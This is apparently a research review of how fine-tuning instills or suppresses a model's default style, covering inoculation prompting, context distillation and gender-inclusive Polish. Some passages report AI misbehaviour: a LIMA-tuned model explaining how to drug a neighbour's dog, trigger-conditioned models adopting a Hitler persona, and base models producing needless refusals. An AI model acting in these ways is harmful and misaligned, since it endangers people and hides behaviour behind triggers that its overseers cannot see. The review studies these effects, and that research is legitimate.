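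The network selected 2,500 examples, or 0.8%, from a mixture of 320,000. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model tuned on these had a win rate of 4.08%, compared with 3.86% for the released version tuned on the full set. With 5,000 examples, the rate was 5.64%. The gaps are small, and the released version came from a separate training run, which could account for some of the difference. The network also learned to favour answers that resemble GPT-3.5's. A company that wants plain prose would have to train its own ranking network on plain answers, or the selection could reinforce the habits the company wants to remove.

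### When to stop tuning

In *Becoming self-instruct*, AlShikh, Daaboul and colleagues (2023) looked for the point where further tuning stops helping. They trained a classifier to tell whether a model's output answers an instruction or continues it. About half of the test instructions were incomplete. If the instruction is only "What if", a tuned model should ask for the rest of the question, while a base model tends to complete it.

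One study tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on about 410,000 examples. The share of outputs that were answers levelled off at 90–95% after about 8,000 examples. Whether an output is an answer is a much cruder property than house style. Adding a short suffix to the prompt raised the untuned 7B model's share of answers from 34% to 75%.

The figure of 8,000 is roughly consistent with LIMA's 1,000 once repeats are counted. Zhou and colleagues chose a version of their model from between the fifth and tenth pass through the examples, by which point it had processed 5,000 to 10,000. Raghavendra and colleagues made three passes, so their 100 examples amount to 300.

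Other behaviour kept changing after the answer format had settled. AlShikh and colleagues asked 100 questions about preferences, such as whether chocolate or vanilla ice cream is better. Most of the shift toward neutral answers came after the first 8,000 examples. They call this later phase "knowledge-infusion", but "it depends on your taste" is as much a way of answering as a piece of knowledge, so the experiment may show one default settling later than another.

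*Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a programming model. A little instruction data was enough for the model to follow instructions. Further tuning mainly affected other tasks and tended to weaken its ability to fill in missing code.

If the aim is only to change the style, these results favour stopping once the style levels off. This means measuring style directly, because the loss can be misleading. During training, LIMA got worse at predicting Stack Exchange answers it hadn't trained on, which is normally a sign of overfitting, but the graded quality of its own answers rose. Zhou and colleagues therefore chose the final version by hand.

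### Estimates for particular kinds of writing

In *Transforming the Voice of the Customer* (2025), a model learned to state customers' needs as professional analysts do. Its performance improved steadily from 75 to 600 examples and then levelled off. Drawing the 600 examples from four product categories worked as well as drawing them from all ten. LIMA needed more varied requests, presumably because it had to answer questions of every kind rather than perform a single task.

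*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compares 30 models, each tuned on the work of one author, with expert human writers imitating the same authors. Readers preferred the model's imitation of the style for 29 of the 30 authors, and the size of the training set made no visible difference. But the reported costs imply roughly 0.9 to 11 million training tokens per author, so even the smallest run used more text than the LIMA dataset. The result suggests that extra data had stopped helping at these sizes, but it doesn't show how little would have been enough.

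The gains from few-shot prompting can level off with even fewer examples. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) put up to 20 excerpts by an author in a prompt, and the imitations were best with five. By contrast, the model in *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) was learning the skill of using new information in its prompt, and its score was still rising at 9,625 examples.

All of these studies measured how well a model did an assigned task, so we can't learn from them how many examples it would take for a style to appear in answers to unrelated requests.

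### From a written norm to training data

People writing examples need more than a norm such as "write formally" to know what to do in each case. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki et al., 2025) describes how over 50 annotators handled this for PLLuM, a family of Polish models funded by Poland's government. The annotators wrote or adapted 38,106 of the roughly 77,600 training examples. Most of the others came from converting existing language datasets.

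The work starts with guidelines that turn the norm into specific rules. PLLuM's answers should be in correct, formal Polish. They use Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text, and a separate document sets out how to format each. Answers should avoid revealing a grammatical gender for the model if possible, and otherwise use masculine forms, because the Polish word *model* is masculine.

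This rule comes up often because Polish past-tense verbs show the speaker's gender. "I wrote" is *napisałem* for a man and *napisałam* for a woman. A model presenting a poem can avoid the choice by writing *Oto wiersz* ("Here is the poem"). If a user asks it to play a grandmother, it should write *napisałam*.

The next step is to collect varied requests, which don't have to follow the norm themselves. PLLuM's annotators wrote both formal and informal questions, and used masculine and feminine forms for the user. If formal answers followed only formal questions, the model might learn to match the user's register instead of writing formally by default. The public sample of 1,278 examples covers 126 subtypes of request.

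The compliant answers can then be written by hand, or a model can generate them with the norm in its system prompt, which is left out of the training data. For a similar purpose, *PersonaFactory* (2026) keeps the user's messages fixed and regenerates the assistant's replies under three conditions: with no system prompt, with one describing the user, and with one describing both the user and a matching assistant. Any difference between the resulting models should then come from the replies. But generated replies can also change in unintended ways. Giving the model a description of the user cut its replies to about half their usual length, so examples meant to teach a tone could also teach brevity. The replies can also contain the generating model's stylistic habits. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of a Polish email in GPT-4's style that opens with a literal translation of "I hope this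 message finds you in good health", which isn't idiomatic Polish.

The dataset also needs cases where the norm doesn't apply. PLLuM's answers are formal, but an email to a close friend or a social media post should be informal if that's what the user wants. Similarly, the model should stay neutral on whether coffee is better than tea, but can state undisputed facts plainly.

Finally, someone has to check the examples. New PLLuM annotators trained for four weeks, the team met weekly, and a senior annotator reviewed every example. The team didn't measure how often annotators agreed, because many requests have no single right answer. That reason makes sense for the quality of a poem, but whether an answer reveals the model's gender is a yes-or-no question. Frequent disagreement about it would show that the rule was unclear.

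The project also produced an informal estimate of how many examples it takes to teach a minor convention. In Polish emails, the text after the greeting and its comma should start with a lowercase letter, and no comma should follow the closing phrase. Early PLLuM models alternated between these conventions and the English ones. Pęzik and colleagues report that fewer than 100 well-written email examples were enough to fix this, but they give no error counts. The requests asked for an email without specifying punctuation, so the examples changed a default, though only for emails. Preference tuning later brought some of the errors back, because many of the preferred answers came from models trained mostly on English. The preference data therefore has to follow the convention too.

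### Rules that depend on context

A model can follow a norm against headings by doing the same thing in nearly every answer, but to follow a context-dependent rule, such as using an inclusive noun when a person's gender is unknown, it must check a condition before it chooses a word.

*Test, then Route* (2026) examines how models follow "if this, then A, otherwise B" rules given in a prompt. The models checked the condition in one band of layers and chose the response in another. The checking mechanism worked across different kinds of conditions and across languages, but the response mechanism was tied to the particular words of the response. The models made constrained choices rather than writing freely, and they had not been trained on the rules. If trained rules work similarly, a model that has learned the inclusive form of "teacher" may still need examples for "surgeon".

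Examples can also leave it unclear when a rule applies. Suppose every person in the training data is of unknown gender, and every answer uses an inclusive noun. The data then fits both "always use inclusive nouns" and "use them only when the gender is unknown" equally well. Ten thousand more examples of the same kind wouldn't show which rule is intended, but a few about a particular man or woman would.

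Such cases may be rare in ordinary requests. If an exception comes up in 2% of requests, a random sample of 100 has about a 13% chance of containing none. Collecting 100 examples of it would take about 5,000 random requests, though annotators who know about the exception can write examples deliberately.

Refusing harmful requests is a context-dependent rule of this kind, and only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples showed the assistant fully or partly doing so. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test requests, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It tended to fail when the harm was implicit. For example, when a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, the model explained how to use an antihistamine. The 13 examples hadn't taught the model to reliably recognize when to refuse, even though the full set had given it a consistent manner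 of answering.

Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that models often generalize less flexibly from fine-tuning than from the same information in a prompt. As a remedy, they had a model draw inferences from the information in its prompt, then added those inferences to the training data. They tested knowledge rather than style, but the same approach might work for a style norm. A model with the full rule in its prompt could write examples for situations that the annotators hadn't covered.

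## When does a trained style appear unasked?

A model that has learned a style from examples may use it in every answer or only when asked. Which it does depends more on the training requests than on the training answers, because the model learns to predict each answer given its request. The answers alone can't determine the behavior, since they look the same in both cases.

### What the requests leave open

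Suppose a company has 1,000 answers in plain prose and wants plain prose to be its model's default. It could write the requests in several ways:

| Training request | Training answer | Simplest rule that fits |
|---|---|---|
| "Why does bread go stale? Answer in plain prose." | Plain prose | Write plainly when told to |
| "Why does bread go stale?" | Plain prose | Always write plainly |
| As in the second row, plus some requests such as "Why does bread go stale? Use bullet points." | Plain prose, or bullets where the request asks for them | Write plainly unless told otherwise |

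The company wants the model to learn the third rule. But data of the first kind fit all three rules equally well, because they include no requests that leave the style open. Data of the second kind fit the last two, because they include no requests for a different style.

When the training prompts ask for plain prose, the training loss favours the narrow rule of writing plainly only when asked. Many models already comply with such a request. Suppose the target response starts with "Mostly", and the instruction raises the probability of that token from 1% to 95%. The loss on that token is then about 0.05 instead of 4.6, and the gradient on its logit has size 0.05 instead of 0.99. The model has little left to learn, so training hardly changes how it writes without the instruction.

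### Training on answers alone

At the opposite extreme, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, trained base models on LIMA's answers with an empty string in place of each request. They used a judge model, with a correction for length, to compare these models with ones tuned on the full pairs. Equally good models would each win 50% of the time. Llama-2-7B trained on answers alone won 43.3% of the time against the fully tuned version, while the untuned base model won 2.4%. For OLMo-7B the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%.

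So the models could match answers to requests without training on any pairs. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models learned to do this in pretraining. To check this, they measured how often a model gives a request's own answer a higher probability than an answer to some other request. The base version of Llama did so 80.4% of the time and the tuned version 77.4%. The base model can already match answers to requests, but it gives all such answers a low probability compared with other kinds of text.

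These figures suggest that a general way of answering can become a model's default without being tied to any request. They don't measure default style, though, because the judge scored overall quality.

### Training on a single task

Hewitt and colleagues then tuned the same base models on five narrow datasets. The requests in the poetry set all had the form "Write a poem called ...", and the answers were poems. These are the win rates against the models tuned on LIMA's full pairs:

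| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The model trained on poems answered in ordinary prose when asked how US states got their names. The model trained on recipes began with a hyphen, as if listing ingredients, but then answered the question fairly coherently. Only the chess model wrote in its training format almost regardless of the request, perhaps because nearly all chess games start with one of a few moves.

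For the mathematics model, the similarity of each test request to the training requests was also measured. When a request closely resembled a school mathematics problem, the answer followed the training style and notation. Most other answers kept only the training style's ending, four hash signs and a whole number.

If a company teaches plain prose only through customer-support questions, its model may well therefore keep using headings when someone asks about history. The email conventions that PLLuM learned from fewer than 100 examples probably stayed in emails for the same reason, which was what the team wanted. Features that fit any answer, such as a fixed ending, seem more likely to spread.

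The experiment is a weak test of house style, though. "Write a poem called ..." names the form of the answer, so the poetry data resemble the first row of the table of requests. A word problem likewise calls for a calculation. Training on these data was therefore unlikely to make the models write poems or calculations unasked.

### Three hand-written rules

Why does such varied training produce a general assistant? Hewitt and colleagues suspected that the required change is very simple, and tested this by writing it by hand. They multiplied the base model's probability for each next token $w$, given the text so far $x$, by a factor from a set of rules, then rescaled the results to add up to 1:

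$$p(w\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)\,p_{\text{rules}}(w\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding a score to each logit. The first rule steadily raised the probability of ending the answer as it grew longer. The second changed the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. For example, it lowered the scores of "I" and "should", which base models often used to start a needless refusal. The third lowered the score of any token already in the answer.

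With these rules and no training, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons with its instruction-tuned counterpart, about as many as the best model trained on a single task. Removing the rule about endings lowered this to 10.4%, removing the repetition penalty to 14.3%, and removing the 15 token changes to 16.3%. The researchers had adjusted the rules by hand on a separate set of requests, and many of the answers were coherent but not very good. Still, training can easily produce such a crude shift by accident. A model tuned for one narrow job is therefore likely to behave like a general assistant on other requests, in a style that comes mostly from pretraining.

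### Naming a trait to keep it out of the default

In October 2025, two groups independently published a method they both call inoculation prompting, which exploits the ambiguity in the training requests. If the training answers contain an unwanted trait, the developer edits the training requests to ask for that trait, then leaves that instruction out when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on school mathematics questions in English, with the answers rewritten in Spanish, all in capital letters. After training, the model used both traits even in answers to general chat requests. When every training example included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish," the model almost never used Spanish without that prompt, but still often used capitals. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model answered in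 Spanish and never in capitals.

This is direct evidence about defaults, since the test requests mentioned neither trait. It also shows that a style taught on one narrow task can spread, unlike most of the mathematics style in Hewitt's experiment. One likely reason is that nothing in an English question about clips or apples calls for an answer in Spanish and in capital letters, so the model learns to write that way in general. Tan and colleagues also started from models that were already assistants, while Hewitt and colleagues started from base models.

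A repetition with the smaller Qwen2.5-7B gives exact figures. Each cell shows the share of answers with only one of the two traits, first under the test prompt "You are a helpful assistant." and then with "Be concise." added to it:

| System prompt in training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for Spanish | 35%, then 75% | 4%, then 0% |
| Asks for capitals | 0%, then 0% | 100%, then 96% |
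| Asks for neither | 1%, then 2% | 3%, then 0% |

The last row is low because that model learned both traits together. In the first row, 61% of the answers under the plainer prompt had both traits or neither, and adding two neutral words to the prompt more than doubled the share with the intended combination. A researcher who tried only one neutral prompt could have reached quite different conclusions about the default.

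Inoculation also works on mixed data. When half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, GPT-4.1 used Spanish about 60% of the time, roughly matching the calculation that a model follows a norm about as often as its examples do. When the instruction was added only to the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French. A company with inconsistent training data might therefore be able to label the answers in the wrong style instead of discarding them.

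### Why naming the trait works

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. To test this, they first taught Qwen to write in Spanish when the system prompt was "You are Bob." and in capitals when it was "You are Alice." They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob." kept Spanish out of the model's default answers about as well as an explicit request for Spanish, while "You are Alice." had a weaker effect on capitals. In a similar experiment with German, the Alice prompt did nothing unless the model had first learned to associate Alice with German, so the effect depends on what the prompt leads the model to expect.

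Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, put a similar idea into a formula. Let $T_{\text{train}}$ be the strength of a trait in the training answers and $T_{\text{asked}}$ its strength when the untrained model receives the training instruction. Training should then change the trait's strength in the default by about

$$k\,(T_{\text{train}}-T_{\text{asked}})$$

where $k$ is the share of the change that carries over to requests without the instruction. Suppose the training answers score 80 out of 100 for brevity and the model's usual answers score 30. With neutral requests and $k=1$, training adds 50 points. If the request "Write a brief response" already brings the untrained model to 75, training adds only 5. If the request brings it to 90, training subtracts 10, and the default ends up less brief than before. Wichers and colleagues observed one such reversal.

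The method was tested on GPT-4.1 mini with about 1,700 training requests. In one test, the training answers were both playful and brief. When the training requests asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as after ordinary training, and hardly any briefer. In the other test, the training answers were empathetic and playful. Asking for playfulness in the training requests kept both traits out of the model's default style. The formula accounts for this, because the untrained model already became more empathetic when asked to be playful.

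Across 32 combinations of traits and training conditions, $k$ was consistently close to 1, though somewhat lower for large effects. This is encouraging for the formula, but the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the training answers, was trained on them and scored the results. Many house styles have traits that overlap like the second pair. For example, warmth and chattiness tend to occur together, so inoculating against chattiness could also make a model less warm.

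### When a fixed prompt becomes a trigger

Some of the effect doesn't depend on what the instruction asks for. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) found that when a model is trained with any fixed prompt, it can learn to show what it learned only when that prompt is present. In one experiment, the training answers were French and playful, and the aim was to keep only the French. Training with a fixed request for playfulness suppressed both traits. Irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about bismuth, also suppressed some traits partly or completely. Replacing the fixed request with thousands of rephrasings restored most of the French and increased playfulness only slightly.

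The results varied between experiments. When Riché and Warncke repeated the test with Spanish and capitals, irrelevant prompts made the traits spread more, and rephrasing the instruction brought back the unwanted trait along with the wanted one. They trained only one model for each condition, so some of these differences may be noise.

If every training example begins with the same system prompt, the new style may depend on that prompt, even if the prompt has nothing to do with style. Varying the prompt helps but may not be enough, because the style can also depend on the markers around the system prompt, even when there is nothing between them.

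In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) showed that a few clean examples can make the wanted trait a more reliable default. They tested six pairs of traits, including French with capitals, and statements of confidence with poetic style. In 95% of the distinct training examples, the request asked for the unwanted trait and the answer had both traits. The other 5% were clean examples, with varied prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait and answers that had only the wanted one. The researchers repeated the clean examples until they made up a quarter of the training.

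On average, models trained this way showed more of the wanted trait and less of the unwanted one than models trained with ordinary inoculation. Under a standard assistant prompt, their results were close to those of a model trained only on clean examples. The variety of prompts mattered. For poetic style, pairing the clean examples with a single neutral prompt produced more of the unwanted trait than ordinary inoculation did. The clean examples also had to show the wanted trait. When the clean answers were neither in French nor in capitals, the model wrote little more French than before training.

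For a company whose examples have the right tone but too many stock phrases, this suggests carefully rewriting a small share of them and labelling the rest. Models still learn the unwanted trait from the labelled examples, though, and Dymkiewicz and colleagues' models produced it when a prompt explicitly asked for it. That is harmless for capital letters, which users may legitimately want, but it shows that the method changes a model's default without removing its ability to produce the trait.

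The trait can also return when nobody intends it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models whose training data led them to identify as Hitler when instructed to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might. They did so in 90% of answers with the instruction and in none without it. Close paraphrases of the instruction also brought the persona back, but dropping "well-known" or "20th-century" prevented this. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts were most likely to bring a behaviour back when they put the model in an internal state like the one it was in during training. Similar wording predicted this less well. These experiments involved personas and other behaviours rather than house styles, but they give reason to test more than one neutral prompt.

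### Context distillation

During training, inoculation adds an instruction that asks for a style, so that the model won't keep using the style once the instruction is removed. Context distillation does the reverse by training a model to answer without a prompt as it would with that prompt, so that a style it used only on request becomes its default.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced the method because a long prompt takes up space and computation in every conversation. Simply fine-tuning on the prompt's text wouldn't do the same job, since it would teach the model to write more text like the prompt. The aim is to reproduce what the model writes after reading it. For a prompt $c$, a request $x$ and an answer $y$, training minimizes

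$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_{0}(y\mid c,x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr)$$

Here $p_0$ is the original model with the prompt (the teacher), and $p_\theta$ is the model being trained without it (the student). $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they match. A simple version of this method, described earlier, is to generate examples with a system prompt and then train on them without the prompt.

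Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, measured how much of a prompt's effect distillation preserves. The teacher received a task description and four worked examples, while the student received only the input. On ten language tasks, distillation raised the student's score for overlap with reference answers from 9.0 to 34.7. The teacher scored 43.4, so the student gained about three quarters of the prompt's benefit.

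Another of their experiments shows how the student can associate an instruction with the wrong cue. They trained it to perform one of four tasks according to a number in the request. When each number appeared in training with only one kind of text, the student largely ignored the number. It performed the text's usual task with 68% accuracy when the number matched the text and 61% when it didn't. When every kind of text appeared in training with every number, the figures were 70% and 16%. Similarly, a model that distils a plain-prose prompt using only support questions could learn to associate plain prose with support.

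These experiments tested task performance, and later ones on pairs of traits come closer to testing style. Wichers and colleagues used context distillation: they generated answers by asking for two traits, then trained a model on those answers paired with neutral requests. The traits became part of the model's default style. Riché and Warncke's experiment shows a weakness of this method. When asked for French and playful answers, their teacher model used French only about three quarters of the time. A student model trained on the teacher's answers also learns these lapses unless someone filters them out.

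*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) changes who writes the training answers. The student answers without the prompt, and training moves its probabilities toward those the prompted teacher would give at each point in that answer. The formula swaps the two distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_{0}(y\mid c,x)\bigr)$$

This could help remove a habit, because the student's own answers contain the unwanted headings. If the student gives a heading a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 1%, writing that heading adds $\log 50$, or about 3.9, to the quantity that training reduces. This argument comes from the formula and still needs to be tested on style.

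### Testing for a default

To tell a default from a skill, a researcher needs to vary both the task and what the request says about style. Suppose the old style uses headings and bullets and the new one is plain prose. The possible results look like this:

| Test request | Default that users can override | Style on request only | Default for one task only | Rigid habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained task, no mention of style | New | Old | New | New |
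| Unseen task, no mention of style | New | Old | Old | New |
| Asks for the new style | New | New | New | New |
| Asks for the old style | Old | Old | Old | New |

Researchers can't distinguish these cases if they only ask for the new style, as Wróblewska and Żuk do, because the third row is the same in every column.

Results will be percentages, and their precision will depend on the number of requests. If none of 100 answers contains a heading, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

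The requests that don't mention style should be tested with several system prompts, since two neutral words made such a difference to Qwen's use of capitals. A reasonable set would include the training prompt, a standard assistant prompt, an unrelated sentence and no prompt. For the no-prompt case, *When Context Returns* (2026), a study of context distillation, deletes the system prompt's text but keeps the markers around it. Riché and Warncke's findings suggest also testing without the markers.

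The unseen tasks should differ from the training tasks in kind as well as topic. For a model trained on factual questions, they might include writing a cover letter, fixing a program and comforting someone after a bad day. Scoring each request's similarity to the training requests, using Hewitt and colleagues' method, would also show whether the style fades gradually as requests become less similar or stops at a particular kind of task.

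It also helps to train a second model on the same answers, but name the style in every request. Any difference between the two models then comes from the requests. If both write plain prose without being asked, the wording of the requests mattered less than the theory predicts.

The tuned model's success with requests for the old style should be compared with the original model's on the same requests. If the original used bullets in 98% of answers when asked and the tuned model does so in 70%, tuning has made the new style harder to override. The obvious remedy is to add training examples in which a user asks for bullets and gets them, like those in the third row of the first table.

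## Can tuning override gendered usage learned from the training data?

Tuning can override much of this usage when a request calls for inclusive wording. In the most detailed experiment, on Polish, the best tuned model made 56% of the changes human experts had made to the same texts, while no untuned model made more than 14%. Researchers know much less about what a tuned model writes when the request doesn't mention gender.

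Changing a model's gendered usage is a harder test of tuning than getting it to write plain prose, which is common in pretraining text. Gender-inclusive Polish is rare, and nearly every Polish text contains the gendered usage that inclusive Polish is meant to replace.

### The generic masculine

Most Polish words for people have a masculine and a feminine form. *Pacjentki* means female patients. *Pacjenci* can mean male patients, but it is also the usual word for patients of both sexes, a use linguists call the generic masculine. Standard Polish often applies masculine nouns to individual women too. Wróblewska and Żuk give the example *niemiecka polityk, Ursula von der Leyen* ("the German politician Ursula von der Leyen"), where the adjective *niemiecka* is feminine but the noun *polityk* is masculine.

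They distinguish gender-inclusive language, which marks every gender explicitly, from gender-neutral language, which marks none. They regard fully neutral Polish as largely unnatural, so their norm mostly adds forms instead of removing them. In standard Polish, "This year's Oscar winners posed on the red carpet" is:

> Tegoroczni laureaci Oscarów pozowali na czerwonym dywanie.

One inclusive version spells out both genders:

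> Tegoroczni laureaci i tegoroczne laureatki Oscarów pozowali i pozowały na czerwonym dywanie.

A shorter version puts an asterisk after the letters that the two forms share, followed by the masculine and feminine endings:

> Tegoroczn\*i/e laurea\*ci/tki Oscarów pozowa\*li/ły na czerwonym dywanie.

### A dataset of corrected texts

To teach this norm, Wróblewska and Żuk released the Inclusive Polish Instruction Set (IPIS). Experts in Polish linguistics manually rewrote passages from laws, institutional documents, stories, news and parliamentary debates. The researchers used no machine-written examples, so that their models wouldn't pick up the biases of larger ones.

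The proofreading part has 23,532 training examples and 5,278 test examples. Each consists of a request, a passage in standard Polish and the corrected passage. The requests are worded in 260 different ways, such as "Transform the text to its inclusive version." The translation part has 1,728 training examples and 456 test examples, covering translation from inclusive Polish into ordinary English and from English into inclusive Polish.

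In a proofreading example about the jury of a piano competition, the experts changed the standard text's *8 Polaków, pianistów i pedagogów* (eight Poles, pianists and teachers) to *8 Pol\*aków/ek, pianist\*ów/ek i pedago\*gów/żek*. In the same passage, they kept the masculine noun for the juror Emanuel Ax and the feminine noun for the juror Bella Davidovich, because the gender of each is known.

### Tuned and untuned models compared

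Wróblewska and Żuk tested seven models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, three of them multilingual and four with extra training on Polish. All were already instruction-tuned, so the experiment added a style to working assistants instead of building assistants from base models. The tuning made three passes through the data. It used LoRA with rank 128, which gives 16 times as many trainable parameters as the rank-8 pairs described earlier.

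The study compared each model untuned, untuned with a few worked examples in the prompt, and tuned. It tried each condition with no system prompt, with a Polish one and with an English one. The system prompt is more than a page long. It tells the model to act as an editor, lists the expressions to replace, sets out which inclusive forms suit which genre, gives rules for grammatical agreement and forbids any other edits. Models tuned with a system prompt were also tested with it.

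Since several inclusive versions can be correct, a program first expands the asterisk and slash forms into full masculine and feminine words. It then compares the model's words with the experts', ignoring their order. The main score is $F_1$, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ so that a model needs both to do well:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Bielik-11B, a Polish model, got the best result. All its scores are percentages:

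| Condition | System prompt | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | None | 41.79 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Untuned | Polish | 60.55 | 1.45 | 9.34 | 2.51 |
| Untuned | English | 60.41 | 1.60 | 13.62 | 2.86 |
| Few-shot | None | 56.21 | 1.09 | 4.57 | 1.76 |
| Few-shot | Polish | 59.15 | 1.35 | 11.83 | 2.42 |
| Few-shot | English | 58.57 | 1.31 | 8.74 | 2.28 |
| Tuned | None | 97.37 | 63.93 | 56.26 | 59.85 |
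| Tuned | Polish | 93.66 | 29.24 | 50.32 | 36.99 |
| Tuned | English | 96.47 | 52.30 | 51.59 | 51.94 |

The other models followed the same pattern. Without a system prompt, their tuned $F_1$ scores ranged from 43.29 for Mistral-7B to 58.62 for PLLuM-12B. No untuned model scored above 3.64, with or without examples and a system prompt. After tuning, the three larger models averaged 57.04 and the four smaller ones averaged 49.46.

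### How much of the gain is a change of habit?

Much of the rise from 0.42 to 59.85 comes from the tuned model making fewer needless changes, so the untuned model's low score doesn't show that it could barely write inclusive forms. The tuned model got 97% of the words right even though it missed 44% of the necessary changes, so a model that copied each passage unchanged would probably get well over 90% right. Untuned Bielik-11B got only 42% right, so it must have altered a lot of text that had nothing to do with gender. Its precision implies about 300 wrong changes for every right one.

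The untuned model's low recall with the short requests partly reflects a misunderstanding of the task. Those requests contain only the instruction to make a text inclusive, without the asterisk or the rule against other edits, so someone following them could reasonably rephrase whole sentences. When the English system prompt included both, the model's recall rose from 0.59% to 13.62%.

Recall is a fairer comparison than $F_1$ because wrong changes elsewhere in the passage don't directly reduce it. Tuning raised recall, the share of needed changes that the model made, from about 14% with full instructions to 56%. That is roughly a fourfold improvement, compared with 140-fold for $F_1$. The effect is still large, and it shows that a few tens of thousands of examples can shift a usage that pretraining reinforced with far more text.

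The task also differs from ordinary writing in ways that could raise or lower recall. Most of a good answer is copied from the passage, which already contains the masculine word, so the model has to avoid copying that word as well as override the usage it learned in pretraining. But the passage also shows exactly which words to consider changing. Neither effect applies when someone asks for a new article, because there is no passage to work from.

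Wróblewska and Żuk list as a limitation that they didn't test whether tuning affected fluency, coherence or meaning. They report that the corrected texts scored over 90 out of 100 on two measures of similarity to the experts' versions. But most of each text should stay the same, so these scores mainly confirm that the tuned models had learned to copy what didn't need correcting. The scores don't measure how well the models write when there is nothing to copy.

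### Why the system prompt hurt the tuned model

The long system prompt lowered the tuned $F_1$ score of all seven models, in both languages. The loss was small for PLLuM-12B, which fell from 58.62 to 54.71 with the Polish prompt, but large for Bielik-11B, which fell from 59.85 to 36.99.

Dividing recall by precision gives the number of changes the model made for each change it needed to make. For Bielik-11B, this ratio was about 0.9 without a system prompt and about 1.7 with the Polish system prompt, but the model made slightly fewer of the needed changes with the prompt. The prompt seems to have made the model edit more freely without helping it find the right places.

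One possible reason is that the prompt permits alternatives that the scoring doesn't treat as equivalent. For some genres, it allows *personel medyczny* ("medical staff") in place of *lekarze i pielęgniarki* ("doctors and nurses"). If the experts had used paired nouns, a model that chose the collective noun would lose points for a legitimate edit. This wouldn't explain why the Polish prompt lowered Bielik-11B's score much more than the English one did, while Mistral-Nemo scored slightly higher with the Polish prompt. Each setting has only one score, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of this pattern.

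### Translation into inclusive Polish

The translation results are much less favourable. Wróblewska and Żuk used two standard scores, BLEU and chrF, which both run from 0 to 100. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with the reference. chrF compares short character sequences instead, so it gives partial credit for the right word with the wrong ending.

Tuning raised Bielik-11B's BLEU and chrF scores when it translated into English. When it translated into Polish, tuning lowered chrF from 71.78 to 55.08 with Polish requests and from 65.30 to 55.92 with English ones. BLEU fell from 41.49 to 34.26 with Polish requests but rose from 27.39 to 35.04 with English ones. The untuned model achieved the best results into Polish, a BLEU of 43.17 and a chrF of 72.82, when given worked examples and the English system prompt.

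They suspect that there was too little data. With so few examples, a model may learn narrow patterns from them and lose some of its earlier skill in translation. But the results for the other models complicate this explanation. These are the chrF scores before and after tuning, without a system prompt and with requests in Polish:

| Model | Into English | Into Polish |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 73.4 → 75.8 | 71.8 → 55.1 |
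| PLLuM-12B | 71.1 → 77.0 | 66.5 → 63.2 |
| Llama-PLLuM-8B | 69.5 → 71.5 | 65.0 → 67.7 |
| Bielik-7B | 66.0 → 71.9 | 64.4 → 64.8 |
| Llama-8B | 42.8 → 61.5 | 62.9 → 65.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 68.0 → 39.9 | 44.3 → 59.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 75.4 → 39.9 | 60.2 → 60.4 |

Only Bielik-11B got much worse at translating into Polish. Mistral-7B, which had been the weakest, improved a lot. So the 1,728 examples were enough to improve a model that translated poorly but seem to have damaged one that translated well, which fits the idea that tuning overwrote existing skill. The two Mistral models got drastically worse at translating from Polish into English. A shortage of inclusive Polish examples can't explain that, because the target text is ordinary English.

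Two entries in PolEval 2025, a competition for Polish language technology, used the same dataset. *Prompt-Based Gender-Inclusive Polish-English Translation Using Bielik Large Language Model with Structured Output* (2025) describes the winning translation system, which involved no tuning. The system gave a newer version of Bielik-11B a carefully written system prompt, worked examples and a fixed output format, and reached a chrF of 88.24 into English and 79.88 into Polish. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the competition used other test passages, but they suggest that the untuned models in the original experiment could have done better with better prompts, at least in translation.

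The gap between the two directions suggests that adding inclusive forms is harder than removing them. Part of the gap probably comes from the difficulty of writing Polish, since the ordinary translation systems that Wróblewska and Żuk cite for comparison also score lower when translating into Polish, though only by 2.5 chrF points.

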